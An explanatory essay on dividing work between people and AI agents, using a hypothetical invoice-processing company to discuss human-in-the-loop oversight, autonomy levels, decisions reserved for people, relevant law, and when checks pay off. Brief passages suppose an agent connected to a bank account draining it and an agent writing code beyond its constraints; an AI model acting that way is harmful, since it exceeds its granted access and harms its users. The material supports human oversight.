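# Dividing work between people and AI agents: what to keep human, how to direct agents, and where to check them

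## What agentic workflows are and what people do in them

In an agentic workflow, AI agents carry out most of the steps and people intervene at some of them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, email, databases or code. A chatbot that answers one question and stops becomes an agent when its owner connects it to a mailbox and a customer database and sets it to chase every overdue bill.

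Researchers have disagreed about what the word "agent" means since the 1970s, and the large AI companies still do, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI defines an agent by its result (the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf), while Anthropic defines it by its method (a language model directs its own process and tool use). Neither definition covers what remains for the person to do, and users can be unsure of this too. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

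### One invoice, from a person to the agents and back

A hypothetical company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, or about 95 each working day. Agents read the invoices, match them to purchase orders (the company's records of what it ordered and at what price), email suppliers about mismatches and update supplier records. They also prepare payments by filling in the amount, account and date, but no money moves at that stage.

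Two of the roles have similar names. The human orchestrator sets the goal, divides the work, directs the agents, decides the questions they refer back, and answers for the result. At this company, that person is the accounts manager. An orchestrator agent is software that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. It can take over much of the manager's dividing and directing, but suppliers and auditors can't hold it accountable for a payment that went to the wrong place.

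The manager starts by writing a brief, the written instructions an agent works from. It gives the goal, the reasons for it, the limits, how to tell when the work is done, and when to ask the manager. Suppose one morning's batch includes a bill for 120 boxes of paper. The orchestrator agent hands it to a reading agent, which extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the quantity and the total. A matching agent finds the purchase order, which is for 100 boxes. The orchestrator agent passes the discrepancy to an email agent, and the supplier replies with an apology, a corrected invoice and a new phone number. A records agent enters the phone number, and a payment agent prepares a payment for 100 boxes. The orchestrator agent then collects the day's results and gives the manager a list of payments ready to go and a shorter list of cases that need a person. If the supplier had asked for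 payment into a new bank account, the brief might have required the agents to escalate, which means pausing to ask the manager.

In a chain like this, software sits between the person and most of the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which consults a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become a user by asking a clarifying question, since it did not start the exchange. Likewise, the manager in the invoice case is the user of only the orchestrator agent. A question from the matching agent goes to the orchestrator and reaches the manager only if the orchestrator passes it on.

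### Planning decisions and execution decisions

A planning decision is a choice of what to do, which approach to take, or what counts as done. An execution decision is a choice of how to carry out the plan. For the invoices, planning decisions include how large a difference counts as a mismatch and whether to pay early for a discount. Execution decisions include which database search will find a purchase order and how to word an email. Reserved decisions are planning decisions that stay with a person for reasons other than the agent's error rate.

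Researchers have begun to count how many decisions of each kind people and agents make, but the two kinds can be hard to separate. Feng and colleagues leave open where long-term planning ends and the short-term planning that an agent might do begins. In the paper order, for example, an email asking the supplier to correct the bill carries out the manager's plan, while an email offering to keep the 20 extra boxes and pay for them changes the plan, even though the same agent wrote it with the same tool.

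### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often confuse three phrases that describe a person's role while a system runs. When a person is *in the loop*, the work waits for that person. When a person is *on the loop*, the work goes ahead while the person watches and can intervene. When people are *out of the loop*, the work goes ahead and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied them to robots that select targets and deliver force. Humans are in the loop if the robot does so only on their command, on the loop if an operator can override it, and out of the loop if it acts without any human input. It also counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that humans were effectively out of the loop,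 a qualification that applies well outside warfare.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a loop with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the process produces no output without their contribution. With a person on the loop, the process produces its output by default, and the person can prevent, change or override it. Suppose the bank will not run a company's payment file until the manager signs it. The manager is in the loop. If the file instead runs at five o'clock unless the manager stops it, the manager is on the loop, even if the screen looks the same. When the manager is ill, the bank pays no one under the first arrangement, but under the second it makes every payment, including any based on an invoice the agents misread.

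A person whose signature is required is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux distinguish this from oversight, which also requires the information, ability and authority to intervene well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their distinction and goes further, claiming that a checkpoint people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. That seems right about catching errors, but a routine signature still delays a payment and puts a name on it.

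Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit single steps better than whole systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but may be able to influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

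Other sources use "human in the loop" more loosely, and sometimes in nearly the opposite sense. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), it means that the AI drives the decisions and people step in only for exceptions and high-risk cases, while "AI in the loop" means that a person keeps the final decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to almost any active participation, from labelling data to validating output. It also notes that agents ask their users for approval as they work, so the person who wanted the task done must now oversee it as well. A buyer therefore learns little from a software supplier's promise of "a human in the loop" without also knowing what the system does when nobody answers a request for approval.

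### Levels of automation

The idea that control comes in degrees is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out a ten-level scale for dividing control between operator and computer. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from this scale, through the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving, to current schemes for AI agents.

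Baum and Laux object that the ten-level scale hides its most important step, from level 5 to level 6, by treating it like any other. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. By their test, this is where the gate becomes a switch, because the computer no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless the person objects.

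Giving a whole system a single level of automation also hides which parts of the task people still do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting a task into four functions: taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The invoice company could automate the reading of invoices completely and the matching almost completely, leave the choice of what to do about a disputed bill to the manager, and let an agent prepare whatever payment the manager chose. Calling that workflow "70 per cent automated" would leave out the most important fact, that the manager still makes that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The manager's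 staff who used to type in invoices now read the cases the agents could not handle, which is harder and takes different skills.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their own scale for AI agents on the user's role. They keep the model, tools, computer, and request the same across the scale. The request is for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

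At the lowest level the user is an *operator*, who runs the work while the agent helps on demand. For example, the user decides to look for reports first and data later, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report and completes lines of code. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, asks the agent to read the reports and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks the agent, the user tells it to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.

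From the middle level upwards, the agent leads. A *consultant* gives preferences, expertise and direction but may be unable to take over the work. In the example, the consultant asks to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis begins, and the agent removes the analysis from its plan. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear or needs permission for an action. In the example, it shows its plan without inviting comment, then asks for a password, access to an analysis tool, and a yes or no on a bullet-point report. An *observer* can read the activity log while the agent does everything up to the finished report, and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

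Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user. They distinguish it from capability, and also from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows with the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A highly capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action, so a company that buys a better model need not give it more freedom. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a person's intervention would add errors.

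Their roles don't match the three loop phrases neatly. An approver is in the loop for actions that need permission and, at best, on the loop for everything else. An observer with an off-switch passes Baum and Laux's test for being on the loop, because pressing it would stop the process, but this is close to the thin supervision that Human Rights Watch treated as no supervision. The roles also describe a user's relation to an agent on one job, so they need the correction that Parasuraman and colleagues made to the older scale. For example, the accounts manager might observe the reading agent, act as a consultant on disputed bills, and approve payments in the same morning.

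Feng and colleagues propose setting an agent's level by running it on test tasks with no help, then with approvals, then with feedback, and so on until it reaches a set success rate. The level depends on the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much supervision the task needs. An agent that rarely needs help with payments may still make an expensive mistake.

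### Approving actions and reviewing output

In action approval, a person permits one step before the agent takes it, as when a manager clears an email to a supplier. In output review, a person examines finished work, such as the day's prepared payments.

The two checks expose different mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the roles a person can take, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction and inspecting the final product, and notes that each gives the person different information and a different workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. If the manager agrees to "pay all matched invoices on Friday", they cannot see that an agent misread a digit in one account number. Reviewing the prepared payments could reveal that error, but would come too late to stop an ill-judged email to a supplier. The choice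 between the two checks therefore depends on reversibility, meaning how completely and easily someone can undo a step's effects, and on verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can tell whether the agent did the step correctly.

Baum and Laux distinguish two kinds of control by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long the wait. A manager who reads Friday's payments on Thursday can still stop one, while one who reads the list on Monday can only change how the agents handle the next batch. Baum and Laux add a third kind, anticipatory control, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them in light of what it does. For example, the brief might forbid any payment above the amount on the purchase order. They suggest that anticipatory control may remain workable where agents act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone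 to react, though they leave the full case for later work.

The number of approvals or reviews is a poor measure of how useful either check is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers. The first measure is the catch rate, the share of errors that a check finds and stops. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers this rate. Feng and colleagues similarly worry that approvers may lose interest and begin approving requests without reading them.

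## Decisions to keep with people however well agents perform

Most reasons for putting a person into an agentic workflow depend on agents making mistakes, so they weaken as agents improve. If the matching agent at the invoice company made fewer errors than the staff who used to match by hand, paying those staff to recheck every match would soon look wasteful. The reasons for reserving a decision for people would hold even if the agent never made a mistake. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have given four main ones. Each justifies reserving fewer decisions than its defenders tend to claim, and keeping a person in place does little good if they only sign off on what the agent decided.

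### Saying what the work is for

The people that work is done for should choose its goal and decide what to give up for it, because the work succeeds when it serves their purposes. Those purposes are partly unsettled until they have to choose. For example, an accounts manager choosing between a cheap supplier and a punctual one may only then find out how much a late delivery bothers them. An agent can search records of past choices, but it can't find a preference there that nobody has formed yet.

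Even when an agent can predict a manager's planning decisions, there is reason for the manager to keep the ones they would mind losing, and few others. An agent with access to ten years of the manager's emails might forecast a choice correctly nearly every time, so that asking would seem only to add delay. But the manager is still free to choose differently, and an agent that acts on the forecast takes that freedom away. Asking is also the only way to find out that the forecast is out of date. These reasons are strong when a choice sets a direction for years, and weak when the manager would happily have left it to a deputy.

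### Having someone to answer for it

People harmed by a decision are entitled to have someone explain it, put it right and take the consequences. An agent can produce an explanation, but no court can punish it in a way that means anything to the person harmed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame after accidents with automated machines, Elish (2019) accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold machines accountable in ways that serve justice. Someone who had no part in a decision cannot fairly answer for it, so it seems that a person has to make every decision that someone must answer for.

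That last step goes too far, because people often answer for things they did not control at the time, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A driver too drunk to steer is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, a manager who chose the agents and set their limits can answer for a payment they never saw.

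This works only if somebody earlier in the chain understood what they were setting in motion. If nobody did, there is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company can therefore compensate a supplier for its AI agent's error even if no employee decided anything, but prosecuting an employee for that error would usually require showing that the employee met those further conditions. The need for someone to be answerable is thus a reason for people to keep the decision to delegate and to set the terms of the delegation. It is a reason for them to keep single decisions only where nobody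 could have set sensible terms in advance.

### Owing someone a human decision

Some decisions have serious consequences for a person, such as the loss of a job, an income or their liberty. That person has a claim to a decision that fits their circumstances, including ones nobody foresaw, and to a decision-maker they can argue with. A machine that applies fixed rules can offer neither, so a human must decide. The most absolute version of this view appears in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the Holy See and others have argued that it is wrong to let a machine control life and death, however advanced it is.

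Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports a more moderate view from legal scholarship, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but justice in the individual case needs human judgement wherever the decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. He adds that people tend to find algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and to feel dehumanised when a machine evaluates them. He had in mind algorithms that could not adapt to a novel case, whereas an agent built on a language model can read a claimant's letter and take an odd circumstance into account. The claim to be heard by another person doesn't depend on the machine being rigid.

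However, human decision-makers also make mistakes and treat people unfairly, and a claimant wrongly refused by a tired official gains little from the official's being human. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. American judges who receive risk scores for defendants frequently override recommendations to release them, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

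Accuracy settles only part of such a decision, though. A machine may be better at predicting whether a defendant will come back for trial. But whether a one-in-five risk of absence justifies locking somebody up is a judgement about what society may do to people, and no later event will prove it right or wrong. The claim to a human decision also belongs to the person affected, who may prefer a fast and accurate machine to a slow official and can give the claim up, so the argument supports an entitlement to a human decision, which is weaker than a prohibition on machine decisions.

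### Keeping power that people can withdraw

The fourth argument is that people should keep the decisions that would leave them unable to take back power they have given an agent. An agent needs access to act, and that access gives it power over whatever it can reach. Some of that power is hard to recover, either because the agent's actions can't be undone or because the organisation has lost the staff and skills to work without the agent. If conditions change or the agent turns out worse than it seemed, the ability to take the power back is the remaining protection.

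Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for keeping decisions with people in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that risk to people rises as users give up more control. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths in the program, then controls how its functions run, then decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers determine which functions exist, so they can block all contact with outside parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code may create a function that its developers never thought to block. They also describe an agent that someone connects to a bank account to make shopping easier, which could then drain the account.

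People should be able to override even a reliable agent, because its good record comes from past conditions that may not last. Supporters of full autonomy argue, as Mitchell and colleagues report, that it could offset human error and irrationality, and that very capable systems could help with climate change and hunger. The argument about human error is strongest for a reliable agent, since overriding one mostly gives people a chance to be wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, as Elish recounts, operators who misread their instruments shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Even so, the harm from keeping an override that is seldom used is small compared with the harm from needing one and not having it.

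"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" offers less evidence than its title suggests. It reviews product marketing, surveys and research, and sorts the claimed benefits and risks by ethical value, but it does not measure harm at any level of autonomy. Its closing example comes from 1980, when American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and the error was exposed only because people compared separate warning systems. That is a reason to keep people involved only as long as machines make such errors. The proposed ban also covers only agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now write and run code routinely, so the ban's scope depends heavily on how firm the constraints are and who may loosen them. The argument reserves for people the decisions to widen an agent's access or relax its limits.

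### When the person decides nothing

All four arguments assume that the person kept in place really decides. Green's study of 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms gives strong grounds for doubting this. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. All 41 assumed that people can supervise an algorithm's advice, but most of the research Green reviewed found that they can't reliably do so. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

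He argues that the policies also do harm by making poor systems easier to adopt. Officials can praise an algorithm for its precision and, when someone complains, point to the human who made the final decision. Austria's public employment service, for example, uses an algorithm to help decide what support each job seeker gets. It has defended the tool both as objective and precise and as a mere "second opinion" that a person reviews.

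Green's best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about errors, bias and due process.

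Green would replace this kind of oversight with a decision made earlier and at a higher level. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it belongs in the decision, show evidence that any human check on it works, and win public approval. His evidence comes from people who received a score or a recommendation, years before today's agents, and he acknowledges that better designs may help. It weakens the case for adding a person to a machine's decision, but not the case for keeping the machine out, which is sometimes the better way to reserve a decision for people.

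Elish describes how the person who was added can become a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had misidentified her, and that switching to Uber's self-driving mode disabled the vehicle's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

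Elish acknowledges that the operators in her cases made mistakes. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up in a stall when they should have pushed it down. All 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and neither pilot at the controls could tell from them what the other was doing. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the technicians escaped blame. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

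The invoice company could easily create a crumple zone too. Suppose a clerk approves 95 payments a day on a screen that shows only names and amounts. If one goes to a fraudster, the company can blame the clerk for approving it, but nothing on the screen could have revealed the fraud, and nobody can explain the decision.

### Conditions for meaningful control

Diplomats and campaigners in the autonomous weapons debate adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Baum and Laux, hold that having a person in the loop is not enough, for example when that person's job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

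The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, which was irrelevant to the task. A payments agent could fail in the same way if it held back bills from new suppliers merely because most past frauds had involved new suppliers.

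The *tracing* condition is that one can always follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who was in a position to take responsibility for it. In their aviation example, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let the pilot do what they ought to do in an emergency, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

Neither condition requires a person to act when the decision is made. An agent working alone overnight could meet both if a competent person set and understood its limits. The clerk approving 95 payments could fail both despite acting on each one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad ends. Their account deals well with answerability and control, but it does not assure the dismissed employee or refused claimant of a hearing from a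 person, so the claim to a hearing needs separate protection.

### What the law reserves

Current law reserves fewer decisions for humans than people often suppose. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, though in the contract and consent cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Green objects that, read literally, the article doesn't cover a decision with even nominal human involvement. European regulators have issued guidance to close this gap, saying that a token gesture or a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement. Green also objects that a right to human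 review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know the right exists.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, disregarding or reversing an output, and stopping the system. The article does not reserve any particular decision for a person. It also does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

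California comes closer to reserving a decision for people. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must tell the employee in writing that the system was the primary basis and that a human reviewed the result, and the employee may ask for a description of the data used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act. Once they show that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it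 did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

The requirement to corroborate is loose, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, as well as personnel files or witness interviews. A manager who checks a productivity score against the productivity figures behind it will usually find that they agree. The Act also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that litigation will test the term. Unionised workplaces can opt out through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the Act and protects workers from algorithmic management. Some aviation and defence work is exempt.

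In 2025 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a predecessor of this law as "overly broad", according to Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another new Californian law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

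### What workers want to keep

Most of the detailed evidence on workers' own views comes from software developers, who were early to use agents. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) reports that developers resisted AI in work tied to their identity or relationships. They let it draft updates and schedule meetings, but kept strategy and dealings with clients. One wrote that stakeholder communication needs "empathy, trust-building, and nuanced understanding". Another wanted everything that touched live systems to stay "behind human gates". *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which is from the same project and draws on 860 Microsoft developers, uses the term *bounded delegation* for this pattern, in which developers wanted AI to take on the overhead of the job and leave them the craft.

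*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers why they sometimes work without an agent. The most common reason was that doing the task themselves was faster or easier (59 per cent). Another 51 per cent wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38 per cent expected that correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. Better agents would weaken the reasons about speed and effort, but not a developer's wish to understand the problem.

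*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found similar limits on planning. Twelve respondents called agents unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decision-making, and none called them suitable. Thirteen found them suitable for some high-level planning, but 23 did not. Twelve is a small number, and these answers may soon be out of date because some complaints concerned what agents could do at the time.

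Workers' preferences about which tasks to keep are evidence of what the work is for, since it serves them too. Employers don't have to follow those preferences, and a developer's wish to keep the craft is no reason for a customer to pay more. Developers are also an unusual group. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) has a better design for learning what nurses or payroll clerks would keep. It audited tasks across the American workforce with 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts.

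### Three hard cases

An agent that scores warehouse staff recommends dismissing a packer whose output has halved since March. The score leaves out that she has been covering the heavy line for an injured colleague. The employer has to decide whether that excuses the fall, and she has a strong claim to put her side to someone who can be persuaded. A named manager may also have to defend the decision before a judge later. The decision is not urgent. A manager should make it, and the agent can collect the documents. The Californian rule would not guarantee this, because a reviewer could corroborate the score from the output figures without speaking to her.

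Refusing a welfare benefit is less clear-cut, because only some refusals require judgement. If the law sets an income limit and the claimant earns twice as much, no judgement is needed, and an accurate agent that explains its decisions clearly may treat people more equally than different officials would. If the refusal depends on whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, somebody has to judge what counts as a good reason, and the claimant should be able to address that person. An agency could let agents grant claims and make purely arithmetical refusals, but send refusals that rest on judgement to an official before they take effect. Reviewing refusals only on appeal would miss the people who never appeal. Green would first ask whether the agency should use an algorithm here at all, and the agency should have to answer that question in writing.

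An emergency can be a reason to let an agent make a medical decision. Suppose a monitoring agent detects at night that a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, while the only doctor on duty is in the operating theatre. The agent controls a pump that can start a treatment. If the hospital reserves every treatment decision for doctors, nobody is available to make this one, and the patient may die without treatment. The patient has a real claim to a human decision, but few patients would insist on it if waiting for a doctor could kill them.

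In split-second emergencies, pilots by default follow an airliner's collision avoidance system, but they can override it, and policies set out when they should. The hospital's doctors can similarly decide in advance which treatments the agent may start, at what dose and for which patients, while it keeps calling for help. The doctors still make the judgement, only earlier, and someone remains accountable for it. Given AB 1979, a California hospital would presumably need to show that the judgement was really the doctors'. If a treatment's risks depend on details that no protocol can foresee, the solution is a second doctor on nights.

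### A test, applied to the invoices

Three questions, in this order, identify a reserved decision.

1. If the agent never made a mistake, would there still be a reason for a person to decide? If not, the decision isn't reserved, and its risks and the ease of checking it should determine who does it.
2. What is the reason? It determines who should decide. Where the reason is purpose, the person whose purposes are at stake should decide. Where it is a claim to be heard, it should be someone the affected person can reach, and where it is power, someone able to withdraw it.
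3. Will that person have the time, information and authority to decide the other way? If not, they should decide earlier, by setting a rule, or the work should stay away from agents.

*Choosing suppliers* passes the first question. An agent can compare prices and delivery records without error, but the comparison doesn't show whether the company would pay 4 per cent more to keep a local firm in business. That depends on the company's purpose, so the accounts manager decides, or the owner if the contract is large. Reordering paper from an approved supplier at an agreed price does not pass, so agents can do it.

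*Withholding payment in a dispute* should be split between the agent and the manager. An agent can hold a bill for three days while it asks the supplier about 20 extra boxes, because it is following a rule the manager has already set. Refusing to pay after the due date is a choice about how the company treats the people it trades with, and it may leave a small supplier unable to pay wages that month. The manager should make that choice after reading the supplier's side, and the supplier should have the manager's phone number.

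*Alleging fraud* is the clearest of the three. An accusation can ruin a business, an apology may not repair the damage, and the accused has a right to face the person who made it. Agents may collect suspicious invoices and show the manager the evidence for each, but they should not be able to email the supplier, the bank or the police. The manager needs to see the documents themselves, because a fraud score of 92 alone gives no reasons the manager could dispute.

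Suppose that in an average month the company takes on eight new suppliers, has 30 disputes that reach the due date and finds two bills that look fraudulent. That makes 40 reserved decisions alongside 2,000 invoices. At 20 minutes each, the decisions take the manager a little over 13 hours a month, or just under 40 minutes each working day.

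## Sorting the remaining steps between people and agents

Reserved decisions take the accounts manager a little over 13 hours a month. The rest of the work, from reading a bill to preparing its payment, can go to an agent alone, to an agent whose work a person checks, or to a person. Nobody is entitled to have a person decide whether an invoice says 100 boxes or 120, so the choice depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm its mistakes do, and how easily someone can find them.

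The manager first lists the steps and decides how finely to divide them. "Email the supplier about a mismatch" looks like one step, but drafting and sending should be separate because a bad draft is easy to delete, while a bad email, once sent, may start a quarrel. "Update the supplier's record" covers both the postal address and the bank account, and a mistake in the bank account does far more harm. A step is small enough when the question "What would happen if this went wrong?" has a single answer. The manager then scores each step and assigns it to a person or an agent.

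### What to score

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it to an AI agent or a person. Five, including duration and computing cost, mostly affect which agent should get the work. The other six affect how much a person should do.

*Criticality* is how much a task matters and how bad the consequences of failure would be. High criticality is a reason to check a step, but not by itself a reason to give the step to a person, who may make the same mistake just as often.

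*Reversibility* determines when a check has to happen, and an irreversible step has to be checked before it takes effect. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. If an agent fails at a reversible step, they would let the system hand the work to another agent automatically. If it fails at a critical, irreversible step, they would have the system stop or escalate to a person.

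*Uncertainty* covers unclear inputs, a changeable environment and doubt about whether the work will succeed. The reading agent faces little of it when a supplier sends the same form every month, and a lot when the bill is a photograph of handwriting. When uncertainty varies this much, checking every item wastes effort, and it is better for the manager to tell the agent which cases to escalate.

High *verifiability* strongly favours giving a step to an agent, because software can often check the result. For example, a program can add up an invoice's lines and compare the sum with the total. For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it until they can. "Find out whether this new supplier is sound" would become checking its registration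 number, checking the name on its bank account, and reading its press coverage. An agent can do the first two almost unsupervised.

Splitting a task can also leave out the original question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI model divide tasks into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This helped with questions about long texts but did not help with spotting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's surface topic, such as gardening advice, and none about the suspicion. Likewise, three clean results on the new supplier don't settle whether to trade with it, so somebody has to stay responsible for that question.

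*Dependence on context* is how much history and background knowledge the step requires, and how sensitive that knowledge is. It is a reason to give the step to a person when the knowledge exists only in people's heads, for example that a supplier's owner has been in hospital and will answer late. Writing this down would let an agent use it, but would also give the agent private information about someone's health.

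*Subjectivity* is the extent to which success depends on preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a "compelling logo", which needs a person to say what they want and react to several attempts. A highly subjective step may be a reserved decision that the manager overlooked.

The manager shouldn't add the six scores together. Changing a supplier's bank account is routine, objective and easy to verify with a phone call, and it needs little context, so a manager who went by the total would probably give it to an agent alone. But it scores badly on criticality and reversibility, and one mistake could lose $30,000.

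*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes an untested design for large markets in which agents bid for tasks. An invoice company doesn't need bidding, but two of the paper's proposals work at any size. The first is a "complexity floor", below which tasks are so short, certain and unimportant that managing the delegation takes more effort than the task is worth. Those tasks don't need scoring. The second is to match an agent's access to the stakes. The records agent could have standing permission to correct postal addresses, but get access to bank details for only one change at a time, after a person approves.

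### When a check pays

A check costs money whether or not it finds anything. Six quantities determine whether it saves more than it costs:

- p, the agent's error rate on the step
- d, the check's catch rate
- L, the loss avoided when the check stops an error
- c, the cost of one check
- f, the rate at which the checker wrongly stops good work
- R, the cost of wrongly stopping it

Without a check, the company loses p × L on the average item. With a check, it pays c every time, still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the errors that get through, and loses (1 − p) × f × R on good work that the checker stops by mistake. Adding the check lowers the total cost when

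p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

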